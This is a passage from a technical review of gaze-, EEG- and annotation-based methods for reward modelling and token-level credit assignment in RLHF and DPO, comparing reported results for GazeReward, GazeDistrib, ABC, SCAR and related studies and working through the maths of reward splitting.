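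Accuracy was more than three points lower with the fixed curve than with the learned one. The final shape of the curve can hardly explain this gap if the fixed widths were 1 and 4, as in the paper's illustration, because the learned widths averaged 0.80 and 3.47. Perhaps each run benefits from its own widths, which varied widely, or perhaps changing the widths during training itself helps by altering the gaze input from step to step.

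The learned widths are only weak evidence that the reward model has learned a property of human vision. On OASST1 and UltraFeedback, the right side was wider on average, as it is in the perceptual span of English readers. On HelpSteer2 it was narrower, even though the text was also English and the gaze predictor was the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that the response pairs in HelpSteer2 were less distinct and so provided a poorer signal for training the widths. They also compared the learned curve with OB1-reader, a simulation of how attention spreads during reading. The rank correlation was 0.91, but a symmetric curve of similar overall width reached 0.90, so the asymmetry made little difference to the match.

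The smoothing results also raise doubts about how much the reward model uses the exact location of each reading time. With the average symmetric width of 3.28, a token in the middle of a long text keeps only about 12% of its own time and the rest moves to other tokens, yet accuracy rose. The model may be using the predicted difficulty of a phrase or sentence, which doesn't require a value for each word. Or the predictor may make many errors on single words, some of which cancel out when averaged over neighbours.

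The two additional datasets add less support than they appear to in the table. On HelpSteer2, the redistributed model's 62.64% is practically the same as the 62.4% that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reached with GazeAdd without redistribution. UltraFeedback produced the largest gain, 8.55 points, and by far the most stable result. But a language model supplied the ratings in *UltraFeedback* (2023), so this gain shows better agreement with that model's ratings. It could still reflect human preferences to the extent that those ratings do.

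### Comparison with current reward models

On RewardBench, GazeReward's best accuracy is far below that of current systems, including some not trained as reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a 70-billion-parameter reward model with a reported score of 95.0. *SESSE* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 1,000 of the benchmark's pairs by having them reason about the two responses and pick the better one. The table combines the results for cases that *SESSE* classifies as clear and as tied.

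| System | How it judges | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, text only | Reward model, 6,567 training pairs | 41.2 |
| Mistral-7B with GazeReward | Reward model, 6,567 training pairs | 60.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Prompted general model | About 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted general model | About 94 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 95.0 |

Qwen2-VL-7B is about the same size as Mistral-7B, so model size cannot explain the whole gap. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues say that they did not aim to compete with larger reward models, and that small base models and small training sets limited their baselines. This is fair, but it also means that gaze has only been shown to help reward models that had much room to improve.

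More preference data can bring much larger improvements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, about 6,000 times as many as GazeReward had from OASST1. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares reward models on another benchmark, RM-Bench. An earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 80,000 pairs averages 64.7, while a newer model of the same size trained on the 40 million averages 96.0. The newer model's data was also better selected, so quantity alone may not account for the full 31-point difference.

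Targeted data also addresses the kind of safety prompt that may have misled the Mistral baseline. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model scores 95.7 on RewardBench's safety pairs after training on a preference dataset made for that purpose.

Papers on newer models often report RewardBench 2 scores, which are not comparable with GazeReward's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Most of its cases have one chosen response and three rejected ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing on them gives 25% instead of 50%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores of 76.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 84.1 for an eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

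GazeReward's 70% on OASST1 compares well with results on ordinary human preferences, though the OASST1 pairs should be easier because the researchers picked responses far apart in the ranking. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), three well-known eight-billion-parameter reward models of the time agreed with people's choices in only 60% to 66% of pairs with English prompts. People disagree with one another about many such pairs, which limits how well any model can predict a single choice.

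Nobody has yet reported adding gaze to a reward model as strong as current ones. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues are confident that GazeReward will scale to larger models and datasets, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is the UltraFeedback experiment with about 62,000 pairs, but it has no text-only baseline. Running that baseline would be an easy next step, since Lee and colleagues already have the data and the training code. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also left for future work the question of whether a policy trained with such a reward model writes better responses.

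## Dividing one reward among the words of a response

A reward model that takes gaze as an input still outputs one number per response, so it doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment. Galliamov and colleagues addressed this problem with GazeDistrib, which leaves the reward model unchanged and divides its score among the tokens, giving larger shares to those with longer predicted reading times. They also tested whether a gaze-fed reward model like GazeReward speeds up training.

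### Reading time as a weight

If R is the score of the response and t_i is the predicted total reading time of token i, GazeDistrib gives token i the reward

$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t_j}}.$$

The fraction is the token's share. Shares are positive and add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to R. For example, if a response of three tokens has a score of 1 and reading times of 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Their sum is 11.11, so the rewards are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The table shows how the rewards change when the score or the scale of the reading times changes.

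| Score | Reading times | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The reading times determine the size of each token's reward, but the score of the whole response determines its sign. Suppose a mostly good answer contains the sentence "The sky borrows its blue from the sea" and gets a score of 1. Readers looked longest at "sea", perhaps because the claim is false, so "sea" gets the largest reward in the sentence. If the answer had scored −1, "sea" would correctly get the largest penalty. GazeDistrib therefore penalizes the word at fault only when the whole response gets a negative score.

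The last two rows show that the split depends on the unit of time. If the sentence about the sky were a complete response and its reading times were in seconds, every word would get between 10.5% and 14.6% of the score, close to an even split. In milliseconds, "sea" would get more than 500 billion times the share of "borrows". Dividing each reading time by the total would give "sea" 25% in either unit.

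Galliamov and colleagues do not state the scale they used. They do publish average gaze values for different kinds of words in the prompts of OASST2, the second release of the OASST data:

| Kind of word | Average predicted gaze |
|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.27 |
| Nouns | 0.23 |
| Adverbs | 0.15 |
| Adjectives | 0.14 |
| Punctuation | 0.13 |
| Determiners such as "the" | 0.04 |
| The word "to" | 0.01 |

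If the formula uses the same scale, a typical verb gets only 29% more reward than "to", and GazeDistrib divides the reward almost evenly. But one of the predictors in GazeReward outputs values above 10. On that scale, a token with a value of 11 would get about 8,100 times the reward of one with a value of 2.

Galliamov and colleagues suggest that GazeDistrib may speed up training by giving more reward to words that carry more information. If so, weights from a program that labels parts of speech should work about as well. Lee and colleagues object that GazeDistrib, like GazeReward, ignores neighbouring words.

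### Convergence in PPO and GRPO

Galliamov and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of OpenLLaMA 7B with prompts from HH-RLHF, and Mistral 7B with prompts from OASST2. They compared ordinary PPO with two variants, one using a reward model that takes gaze data as input and the other using GazeDistrib.

Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so the researchers evaluated all the policies with a separate reward model not used in training. This model agrees with the human choice in 69% of HH-RLHF pairs. The table shows how much each policy's score improved from its starting point, with the variation over what the researchers describe as three runs.

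| Method | HH-RLHF: steps | HH-RLHF: score | OASST2: steps | OASST2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Gaze-fed reward model | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Training converged 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast with gaze. The differences in final scores were roughly no larger than the variation between runs, and on OASST2 both gaze methods scored slightly below ordinary PPO. The experiments therefore show faster training but not better responses, and Galliamov and colleagues interpret them the same way.

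The reported differences in steps are much larger than the variation between runs, but it is unclear how the researchers measured them. They do not define when a run counts as converged. An average of three whole numbers also cannot end in .4, so they must have interpolated between steps or used a different number of runs. They tried several learning rates and batch sizes but do not report which they chose, and a run with a higher learning rate could converge sooner for that reason alone.

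The gaze-fed reward model adds another uncertainty because it replaces the ordinary one. If its scores are more spread out than the ordinary model's, they outweigh the drift penalty more easily, and the policy may change faster. GazeDistrib avoids this problem by keeping the ordinary reward model. It also needs little extra compute because the gaze predictors are so small.

With GRPO, both gaze methods were about 1.3 times as fast. This evidence is weaker because the published graph shows only training rewards, not scores from the separate reward model. In the PPO experiment with Mistral, training rewards hardly differed between methods even though the separate scores differed. Galliamov and colleagues consider the separate scores more reliable. They also do not explain how they gave tokens different rewards in GRPO, which normally credits all tokens in a response equally.

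### Other ways to divide the score

GazeDistrib adapts attention-based credit (ABC), the method from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that divides the reward using the reward model's attention weights. The reward model calculates its score at the last token of the response, using information from all the earlier tokens. ABC averages the attention weights for this step over the attention heads in the model's last layer, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them as each token's share of the reward. The model has already calculated these weights, so ABC adds almost no computation.

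Attention weights cannot be negative, so ABC has the same problem with signs as GazeDistrib. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the last layer shows only part of how a reward model reaches its score. In its example, ABC gave a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost nothing to important earlier words.

SCAR instead divides the score with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's total among its members. It blanks out parts of the response, scores what is left, and calculates how much each part adds on average. Suppose the full answer about the sky scores 0.8, its correct explanation alone scores 1.5, and the false clause alone scores −0.5. The explanation adds 1.5 if it comes first and 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 1.4. The false clause adds −0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7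 if it comes second, so its share is −0.6. The shares add up to the full score of 0.8, and only the false clause gets a penalty.

The calculation takes a lot of compute because the reward model has to score each combination of parts separately. For 1,000 training steps with a one-billion-parameter model, SCAR took 48 GPU hours when it scored tokens and 7 when it scored phrases. Cao and colleagues found no clear loss from using phrases, but compared only one run of each. The method also assumes that the reward model gives sensible scores to text with gaps in it.

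ABC and SCAR, unlike GazeDistrib, were each compared with an even split, which gives every token the same reward. The next table shows average rewards from the two sets of experiments. "Weighted split" means ABC in the first three rows and SCAR in the last three.

| Experiment | Task | All at the end | Even split | Weighted split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
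| ABC | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC | Dialogue, HH-RLHF | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR | Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR | Dialogue, HH-RLHF | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The ABC dialogue experiment is the most relevant to GazeDistrib because it used the same starting policy and dataset. Splitting the reward evenly among the words achieved 86% of ABC's gain over ordinary RLHF without any information about which words mattered. Much of GazeDistrib's speed could likewise come from spreading the reward across the response.

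But the even split did worse than ordinary RLHF in the SCAR dialogue experiment. The ABC figures are averages over all of training, so faster learning raises them, while the SCAR figures come from trained policies on test prompts. An even split might therefore speed up early training and still lead to a worse final policy. This cannot explain the film review results, where the even split did worse than ordinary RLHF in the ABC experiment and better in the SCAR experiment.

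The weighted splits had the highest average in all six rows, so which words get the reward seems to matter. Automatic judges also preferred responses from models trained with these splits. In dialogue, one judge chose ABC over ordinary RLHF in 69% of comparisons, and another chose SCAR over ordinary RLHF in 56% and over ABC in 55%.

How PPO estimates credit explains why even an uninformative split can help. For each token, PPO estimates an advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than the value network predicted at that point. Unexpected rewards count less the later they come, usually by a constant factor per token. With a typical factor of 0.95, an unexpected reward 100 tokens later gets only 0.6% of its full weight. A reward at the end therefore affects early tokens mainly through the value network, which needs many updates to learn to predict it. Any split puts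 some reward near every token, which makes the value network's task easier. In the ABC dialogue experiment, the value network's error was much lower than in ordinary RLHF.

Galliamov and colleagues compared GazeDistrib only with ordinary training and the reward model that takes gaze data as input. To show that gaze contributes something, they would also need to compare GazeDistrib with an even split, ABC, shuffled reading times, and weights based on word length or part of speech. The even split is the most urgent comparison, and it requires only setting every t_i in the formula to the same value.

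### Whether the division changes what the policy learns

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged. The argument uses potential-based shaping, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains, extra rewards preserve the best policy if they have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

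where s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, Φ is any function of the situation, and the discount factor γ is 1 in these experiments. For text generation, the situation is the prompt and the response so far. The extra rewards cancel when added up over a whole response, apart from the first and last values of Φ. Bonuses without this structure can change the best policy, for example by making longer responses more profitable.

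For ABC, the proof sets Φ equal to the final score multiplied by the shares given out so far. Neither is known until the response is complete, so Φ is a function of the text so far only if the policy always finishes a given text in the same way. According to the appendix, the proof fails if ABC completely replaces the final reward, but that setting did best on film reviews.

Cao and colleagues give a simpler argument for SCAR that also covers GazeDistrib. If w_i is the share of token i, the total reward is

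$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i = R(x,y)\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i = R(x,y).$$

Every complete response earns the same total as before, so the policy with the highest expected total also stays the same.

This argument is correct, but PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward, not with the total. The following derivation, which is not from any of these papers, shows that the difference matters. It leaves out the drift penalty and PPO's weighting of later prediction errors.

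The direction that raises the expected score fastest is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; R(x,y)\right].$$

Here y_t is token t and y_{<t} is the text before it. After division, the rewards from token t onward add up to R(x,y)(1 − C_{t−1}), where C_{t−1} is the sum of the shares of all earlier tokens. The update therefore omits

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; R(x,y)\,C_{t-1}\right].$$

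Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless because the choice of token t cannot affect them, so the omitted term averages to zero. Here, however, each earlier reward is a fraction of the score R, and the choice of token t changes both R and the fractions.

Suppose the policy answers a question about the colour of the sky with "Bright blue" half of the time and "Bright cerulean" the other half. The reward model gives these answers scores of 1 and 0.8, respectively. The predicted reading times are 1 for "Bright", 1 for "blue" and 3 for "cerulean".

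| Second token | Score | Advantage without division | Share | Reward for second token | Advantage with GazeDistrib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1.0 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| cerulean | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

Without division, the expected score is 0.9 and training makes "blue" more likely. With GazeDistrib, the expected reward for the second token is 0.6 and training makes "cerulean" more likely, even though the response containing it scores lower than "Bright blue". This happens because GazeDistrib gives half of the reward for "Bright blue" to "Bright", and PPO does not count that half when it evaluates the second token.

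The result also depends on the reward model's zero point. Subtracting 1 from both scores does not change which response the model predicts people will prefer, but the rewards for the second token become 0 for "blue" and −0.18 for "cerulean", so training now favours "blue". The distortion favours words that readers look at for longer when scores are positive, and works against them when scores are negative. ABC, SCAR and an even split have the same general problem, because in all of them earlier rewards depend on later tokens.

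One way to avoid the problem is to base each reward only on the text so far. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) similarly gives each turn of a conversation the change in a potential, and gives the last turn the final score minus the credit already given. If "Bright" gets 0.3 whatever follows, then "blue" gets 0.7 and "cerulean" gets 0.5, which preserves the difference of 0.2 between the two responses' scores. This works as long as the potential after each turn does not depend on later turns. GazeDistrib would need a predictor that uses only the text so far, and it could no longer divide by a sum over the whole response.

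Even correct shaping does not guarantee faster training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem only concerns which policies are best, and that a poor potential can slow learning without limit. *RED*, which takes token rewards from the reward model's own scoring layer, proves that potential-based shaping leaves every token's true advantage unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from making those advantages easier to estimate.

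In long responses, one token usually changes the earlier shares only slightly, but its effect on the score still matters. Suppose a false word at position 180 of 200 lowers the score by 1. With an even split, the rewards from that word onward fall by only 21/200 in total, or about 0.11, so training corrects the mistake much more weakly than if the whole score came at the end. Nobody has measured how much this affects GazeDistrib, but its final scores were close to those of ordinary PPO, which suggests the distortion did little harm in those runs.

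### Spans marked by people

People can mark passages as good or bad, a distinction that gaze doesn't provide. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark three categories of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; incorrect or unverifiable claims; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category. The first model gives every part of a sentence +1 or −1, and the second scores whole sentences in a similar way.

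Marking faults in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers to a question in pairs, and each task cost $1.65 per question. When workers compared 200 answers from the two policies, they preferred the one trained on marked faults in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. The advantage is small, but the preference-trained policy had been trained on this kind of overall comparison. The reward model for missing information matched people's judgments on 71% of pairs, compared with 57% for the model trained on overall preferences.

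In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested density without new human feedback. They used an automatic toxicity detector as the reward, either once for the whole text or after every sentence. A sentence's reward was how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. This reward does not depend on later sentences, so it avoids the distortion described above. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Dense rewards can therefore help when each one reflects what its part of the text contributed.

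CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured how much time more precise marking adds. Their annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds when they also marked what they liked and disliked and gave reasons. They marked 4.7 disliked passages per response, or more than nine per pair, so each disliked passage added less than four seconds.

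CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to guide revisions rather than to assign token rewards. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it to prefer each version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for the same model trained on ordinary preference pairs. The size of this difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. Some of the gain may also come from the rewriting itself, since the study did not include a version in which the model revised its responses without human marks.

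Annotators often mark different passages. Agreement on exact spans was negligible in this study and low in the earlier one, although Wu and colleagues' workers agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained an error. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark everything, so they may still criticise an unmarked passage if asked about it. Marks are therefore more reliable for training at the level of sentences than of single words, and a missing mark is weak evidence of approval.

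### Marks and token rewards from models

Language models can now produce such marks themselves. *Text2Grad* (2025) has OpenAI's GPT-4o criticise a summary and name up to two phrases that greatly improve it and up to two that noticeably harm it, then uses this feedback in reinforcement learning. Unlike predicted reading times, these marks show whether a phrase helps or harms the summary, and they come with a written reason.

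*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on three tasks: finding mistakes in texts generated from data, finding translation errors, and finding propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost a fraction as much per mark. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The tasks also have detailed guidelines for what counts as an error, which makes them easier to delegate than judging what a reader would like.

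Other methods need no marks. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, gives more credit to tokens where the policy was uncertain what to write next. It estimates the credit for each segment of the response before adjusting it for single tokens, because multiplying one noisy score for the whole response by token weights, as GazeDistrib does, often makes the training signal noisier. In the ABC dialogue experiment, however, the value network had less error, so the outcome may depend on the task and on how uneven the weights are.

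| Source of token rewards | New human judgement about words | Can credit one part and penalise another | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeDistrib | No | No | One small gaze predictor |
| ABC | No | No | Almost none |
| SCAR | No | Yes | 7 GPU hours per 1,000 steps for phrases, 48 for tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 6 minutes and $1.65 per question |
| Kasner and colleagues | No | Yes, if used as rewards | A fraction of the human cost |

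GazeDistrib has no obvious advantage in this table. Like ABC, it takes little compute and adds no new human judgement. Recorded gaze would add evidence from a real reader, but it is unclear whether that evidence would point to the right words.

### Gaze, highlights and model saliency

de Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking*, compared where readers look with the words that people highlight when asked. Twenty people read short texts averaging about 22 words, each of them polite, impolite, positive or negative. The texts came from an existing dataset in which three annotators per text had highlighted the words that conveyed its style.

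The researchers wanted eye movements that reflected style rather than general reading difficulty, so they told participants the style of each block of ten texts but included two texts of a different style. For example, an unexpected polite text should make readers look longer at the words that make it polite. For comparison, other participants read the same text in a block where its style was expected.

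They then compared gaze and highlights with two measures from language models. One estimates how strongly each word affects a model's classification of the style, and the other is surprisal. For every measure, they counted the units of text above the median as important. They calculated the overlap between two measures by dividing the number of units important on both by the number important on either. The overlap of gaze with highlights, and with the classification measure, was between 0.26 and 0.31. The overlap of all three was between 0.05 and 0.06.

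de Langis and Kang describe this as partial agreement, but it is no better than chance. If two measures each select half of the units at random, they share a quarter and together cover three quarters, for an overlap of 0.33. For three random measures it would be 1/7, or 0.14. Ties at the median could have made the selections smaller than half and so lowered these figures somewhat. But the correlations between the scores were also mostly near zero, which fits the same conclusion.

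Unexpected styles affected reading times only slightly. In a statistical model of the total time on each unit, the effect of an unexpected style was 2.4 times its standard error, compared with 32 times for length and 18 times for word frequency. Raw reading times would therefore mostly reflect length and word frequency, even in an experiment designed to bring out style.

de Langis and Kang also gave GPT-3 a few examples with the important words listed and asked it to classify new texts. Listing the words had little effect on its accuracy, whether they came from gaze, highlights or a model. This makes it hard to say which source was best, and the study is too small to settle the matter. It also concerns style rather than preference, and the people who highlighted the words were not the ones whose eyes the researchers tracked.

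Individual examples suggest why gaze and highlights differ. In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted "thank you", while readers looked longer at "your kind comment". Readers recognise a familiar polite phrase quickly and spend their time on what follows. If a reward model scored this sentence highly for its politeness, dividing the score in proportion to reading time would give most of the reward to the words after "thank you".

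## Gaze in preference pairs, loss terms and decoding

GazeReward and GazeDistrib both depend on a reward model. Other researchers have used perception signals without one, to choose between two texts for DPO, add a term to the training loss, weight individual tokens, and steer a model while it generates text.

### Building preference pairs from a reader's signals

Measurements of a reader could in principle replace the annotator's preference label in the pairs that DPO uses. Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) proposed eye tracking as the source of feedback in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*. They used DPO for controlled sentiment generation, where a model must write text with a given sentiment, and concluded that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning.

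Building pairs this way requires a rule for choosing between two texts based on their measurements. Reading time alone is not enough, because people linger for opposite reasons. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) also worked on sentiment but learned the rule from labelled examples. They used EEG, with eye tracking only to match each word to its stretch of the EEG recording.

Their recordings came from ZuCo, in which 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to infer the sentiment of each. The sentences already had labels: 140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and proceeded in three steps:

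1. They trained a decoder, a version of Llama 3 8B that outputs one score per sentence, to score the positive sentence in each pair higher. Its input was the text plus 840 EEG values per word, joined to the text in the same way as in GazeConcat.
2. The decoder scored sentences that were not in its training data, and the higher-scoring sentence in each pair became the chosen one. Repeating this over ten splits of the data gave 3,640 pairs.
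3. They used these pairs to train GPT-2 large with DPO to write positive film reviews.

The table shows how often the decoder picked the positive sentence, in percent.

| Decoder input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3 ± 0.6 | 79.1 ± 0.9 |
| Text and EEG | 82.9 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 0.5 |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4 ± 2.8 | 77.4 ± 2.3 |

Random numbers lowered accuracy, so neither noise nor the extra network explains the benefit of EEG. The result also makes noise a less likely explanation for GazeReward's gains, since the base models and the joining method were the same. However, 840 random values per word may lower accuracy more than one or two would.

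The EEG input may show which words are short or common rather than how the reader reacted to the text, because readers often skip such words and a skipped word has no fixation from which to take EEG. The experimenters had also asked the readers to judge the sentiment, so the signal may partly reflect that deliberate judgement.

For the final comparison, Harada and Oseki used 506 pairs made from 47 sentences that people had also rated on a five-level scale. They trained one policy on choices from these ratings, one on choices from the EEG decoder and one on choices from the text-only decoder. GPT-4o then judged which policy's reviews were more positive. The EEG policy did about as well as the other two, or slightly better. Since the text-only policy did nearly as well without needing EEG from a reader, the experiment gives little evidence that EEG improved the final model.

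The method also needs labels to train the decoder, so it would save work only if people read much more text while wearing electrodes than they label. The decoder receives thousands of values for a 20-word sentence but reduces each pair to a single choice, so the density of the signal is lost before the policy's training begins. DPO then gives every token of a response the same weight.

Sentiment is an easy test case because software can score it, and Harada and Oseki checked the outputs with an automatic sentiment classifier. They also found that more training pairs made the policy more positive even where this did not fit the prompt. For example, one review opened with the question of whether anyone needs a 77-minute film on its subject, and the trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film.

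### A gaze term in the DPO loss

In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) kept the ordinary preference labels and added a gaze term to the DPO loss. They hoped gaze would show how strong each preference was, which the labels leave out. Their task was to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so each pair had a correct answer and the model did not have to generate text.

A long look is less ambiguous in this task than in most. According to the research that Bondar and colleagues review, readers slow down and look back when they reach a grammatical error. Outright errors disrupt reading immediately, while milder oddities mostly show up later, in rereading and total reading time.

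The recordings came from CoLAGaze, for which 42 people read sentences from CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. CoLAGaze has 153 pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of a sentence, and each person read only one version from each pair. Bondar and colleagues used data from the 38 people with good calibration, which gave them 5,814 readings, or about 19 per version.

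They summarised each reading as a short list of features for the whole sentence, such as the number of fixations or their total duration, and kept the features that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. Let g₁ be this list for someone who read the grammatical version and g₀ the list for someone who read the ungrammatical one. Let h₁ and h₀ be the model's own representations of the two sentences, which are averages over the tokens in its last layer. The new loss is

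$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\cos(h_1,h_0)\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert .$$

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The last factor is the distance between the two readers' gaze features, and α sets the weight of the whole term.

Suppose the pair is "The sky borrows its blue from the sea" and "The sky borrow its blue from the sea". The two gaze features are the number of fixations and the number of regressions, both in standard deviations from the mean. The cosine is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

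| Reader of the grammatical version | Reader of the ungrammatical version | Gaze distance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.7) | 1.0 | 0.090 |
| (−0.2, −0.1) | (1.3, 1.9) | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | (−0.2, −0.1) | 1.0 | 0.090 |

The gaze features are fixed numbers, so training can lower this term only by lowering the cosine:

$$\nabla\big(\alpha\,\cos(h_1,h_0)\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert\big) = \alpha\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert\;\nabla\cos(h_1,h_0).$$

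In all three rows, training pushes the two representations apart, and the gaze distance only changes how hard it pushes, which is 2.5 times as hard in the second row as in the other two. The added loss is the same in the last row as in the first, even though the grammatical sentence in the last row was the harder one to read. The model also gets no information about which word made a sentence hard to read.

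The gaze term also does not express strength of preference directly, because it leaves the DPO part of the loss unchanged. Bondar and colleagues mention a method that uses explicit graded feedback to attach a quality margin to each pair. A margin based on gaze would serve their aim more directly.

For each sentence pair, they drew 20 random pairs of readers, one for each version, and treated each reader pair as a separate training example. This made 3,060 examples. The cosine does not depend on the readers, so for a given state of the model the average over the 20 examples is

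$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\cos(h_1,h_0)\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert = \cos(h_1,h_0)\,\bar d,$$

where Δ_k is the gaze difference for reader pair k and d̄ is the average distance. Apart from small changes in the model between updates, the 20 reader pairs therefore provide one number per sentence pair.

That number also includes differences between people. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average features for the two versions, and V₁ and V₀ are the total variances among their readers, then

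$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2 + V_1 + V_0 .$$

The distance would be greater than zero even if the error had no effect on reading, because readers differ in speed.

### What the gaze term adds

Bondar and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and then tested it without gaze data. The model classified single CoLA sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table gives results first for sentences similar to the training data, then for sentences from other sources. F1 combines the share of grammatical sentences the model identifies with the share of its "grammatical" answers that are correct. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

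| Training | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 / 72.9 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.473 / 0.428 |
| DPO, text only | 72.6 / 67.2 | 0.778 / 0.734 | 0.460 / 0.406 |
| DPO and cosine, no gaze | 76.2 / 73.7 | 0.822 / 0.793 | 0.471 / 0.452 |
| DPO and gaze, all features | 80.2 / 79.3 | 0.864 / 0.855 | 0.510 / 0.502 |
| DPO and gaze, counts only | 79.5 / 78.8 | 0.858 / 0.848 | 0.499 / 0.496 |
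| All features, average reader | 79.8 / 78.2 | 0.868 / 0.854 | 0.490 / 0.455 |
| Counts only, average reader | 76.2 / 73.1 | 0.821 / 0.788 | 0.472 / 0.436 |
| Counts only, average reader, with synthetic gaze | 76.2 / 73.5 | 0.821 / 0.791 | 0.471 / 0.446 |

With all gaze features, accuracy was 3.6 and 6.5 points higher than the model's accuracy before DPO. It was 7.6 and 12.1 points higher than with text-only DPO, which had lowered the model's accuracy, perhaps because there were only 153 pairs.

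Without gaze, the cosine achieved 48% of the gain over text-only DPO on similar sentences and 54% on the others, so about half of the benefit comes from pushing all the pairs apart equally.

The other half may come from pushing harder. Removing the gaze distance also changes the average size of the push, and with several features this distance could well be around 3. Adding features can only increase the distance between two readers, and the distance between two average readers can't exceed the average distance between individual readers. So if a harder push is better, accuracy should be higher with all features than with counts alone, and higher with individual readers than with the average reader. All eight comparisons in the table go in that direction.

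Real information in the gaze data could produce the same order, and the explanation fails if the researchers adjusted α separately for each version. Two simple controls would help, one replacing every distance with the overall average and the other swapping the distances among sentence pairs.

The three scores together also show how the model's answers changed. About 70% of CoLA sentences are acceptable, and the reported Matthews correlations for similar sentences fit this share. If A is the accuracy, the share of all test sentences that are grammatical and recognised as such is

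$$\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)} .$$

With all gaze features, this is 0.864 × 0.198 / 0.272 = 0.63, or 90% of the grammatical sentences. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

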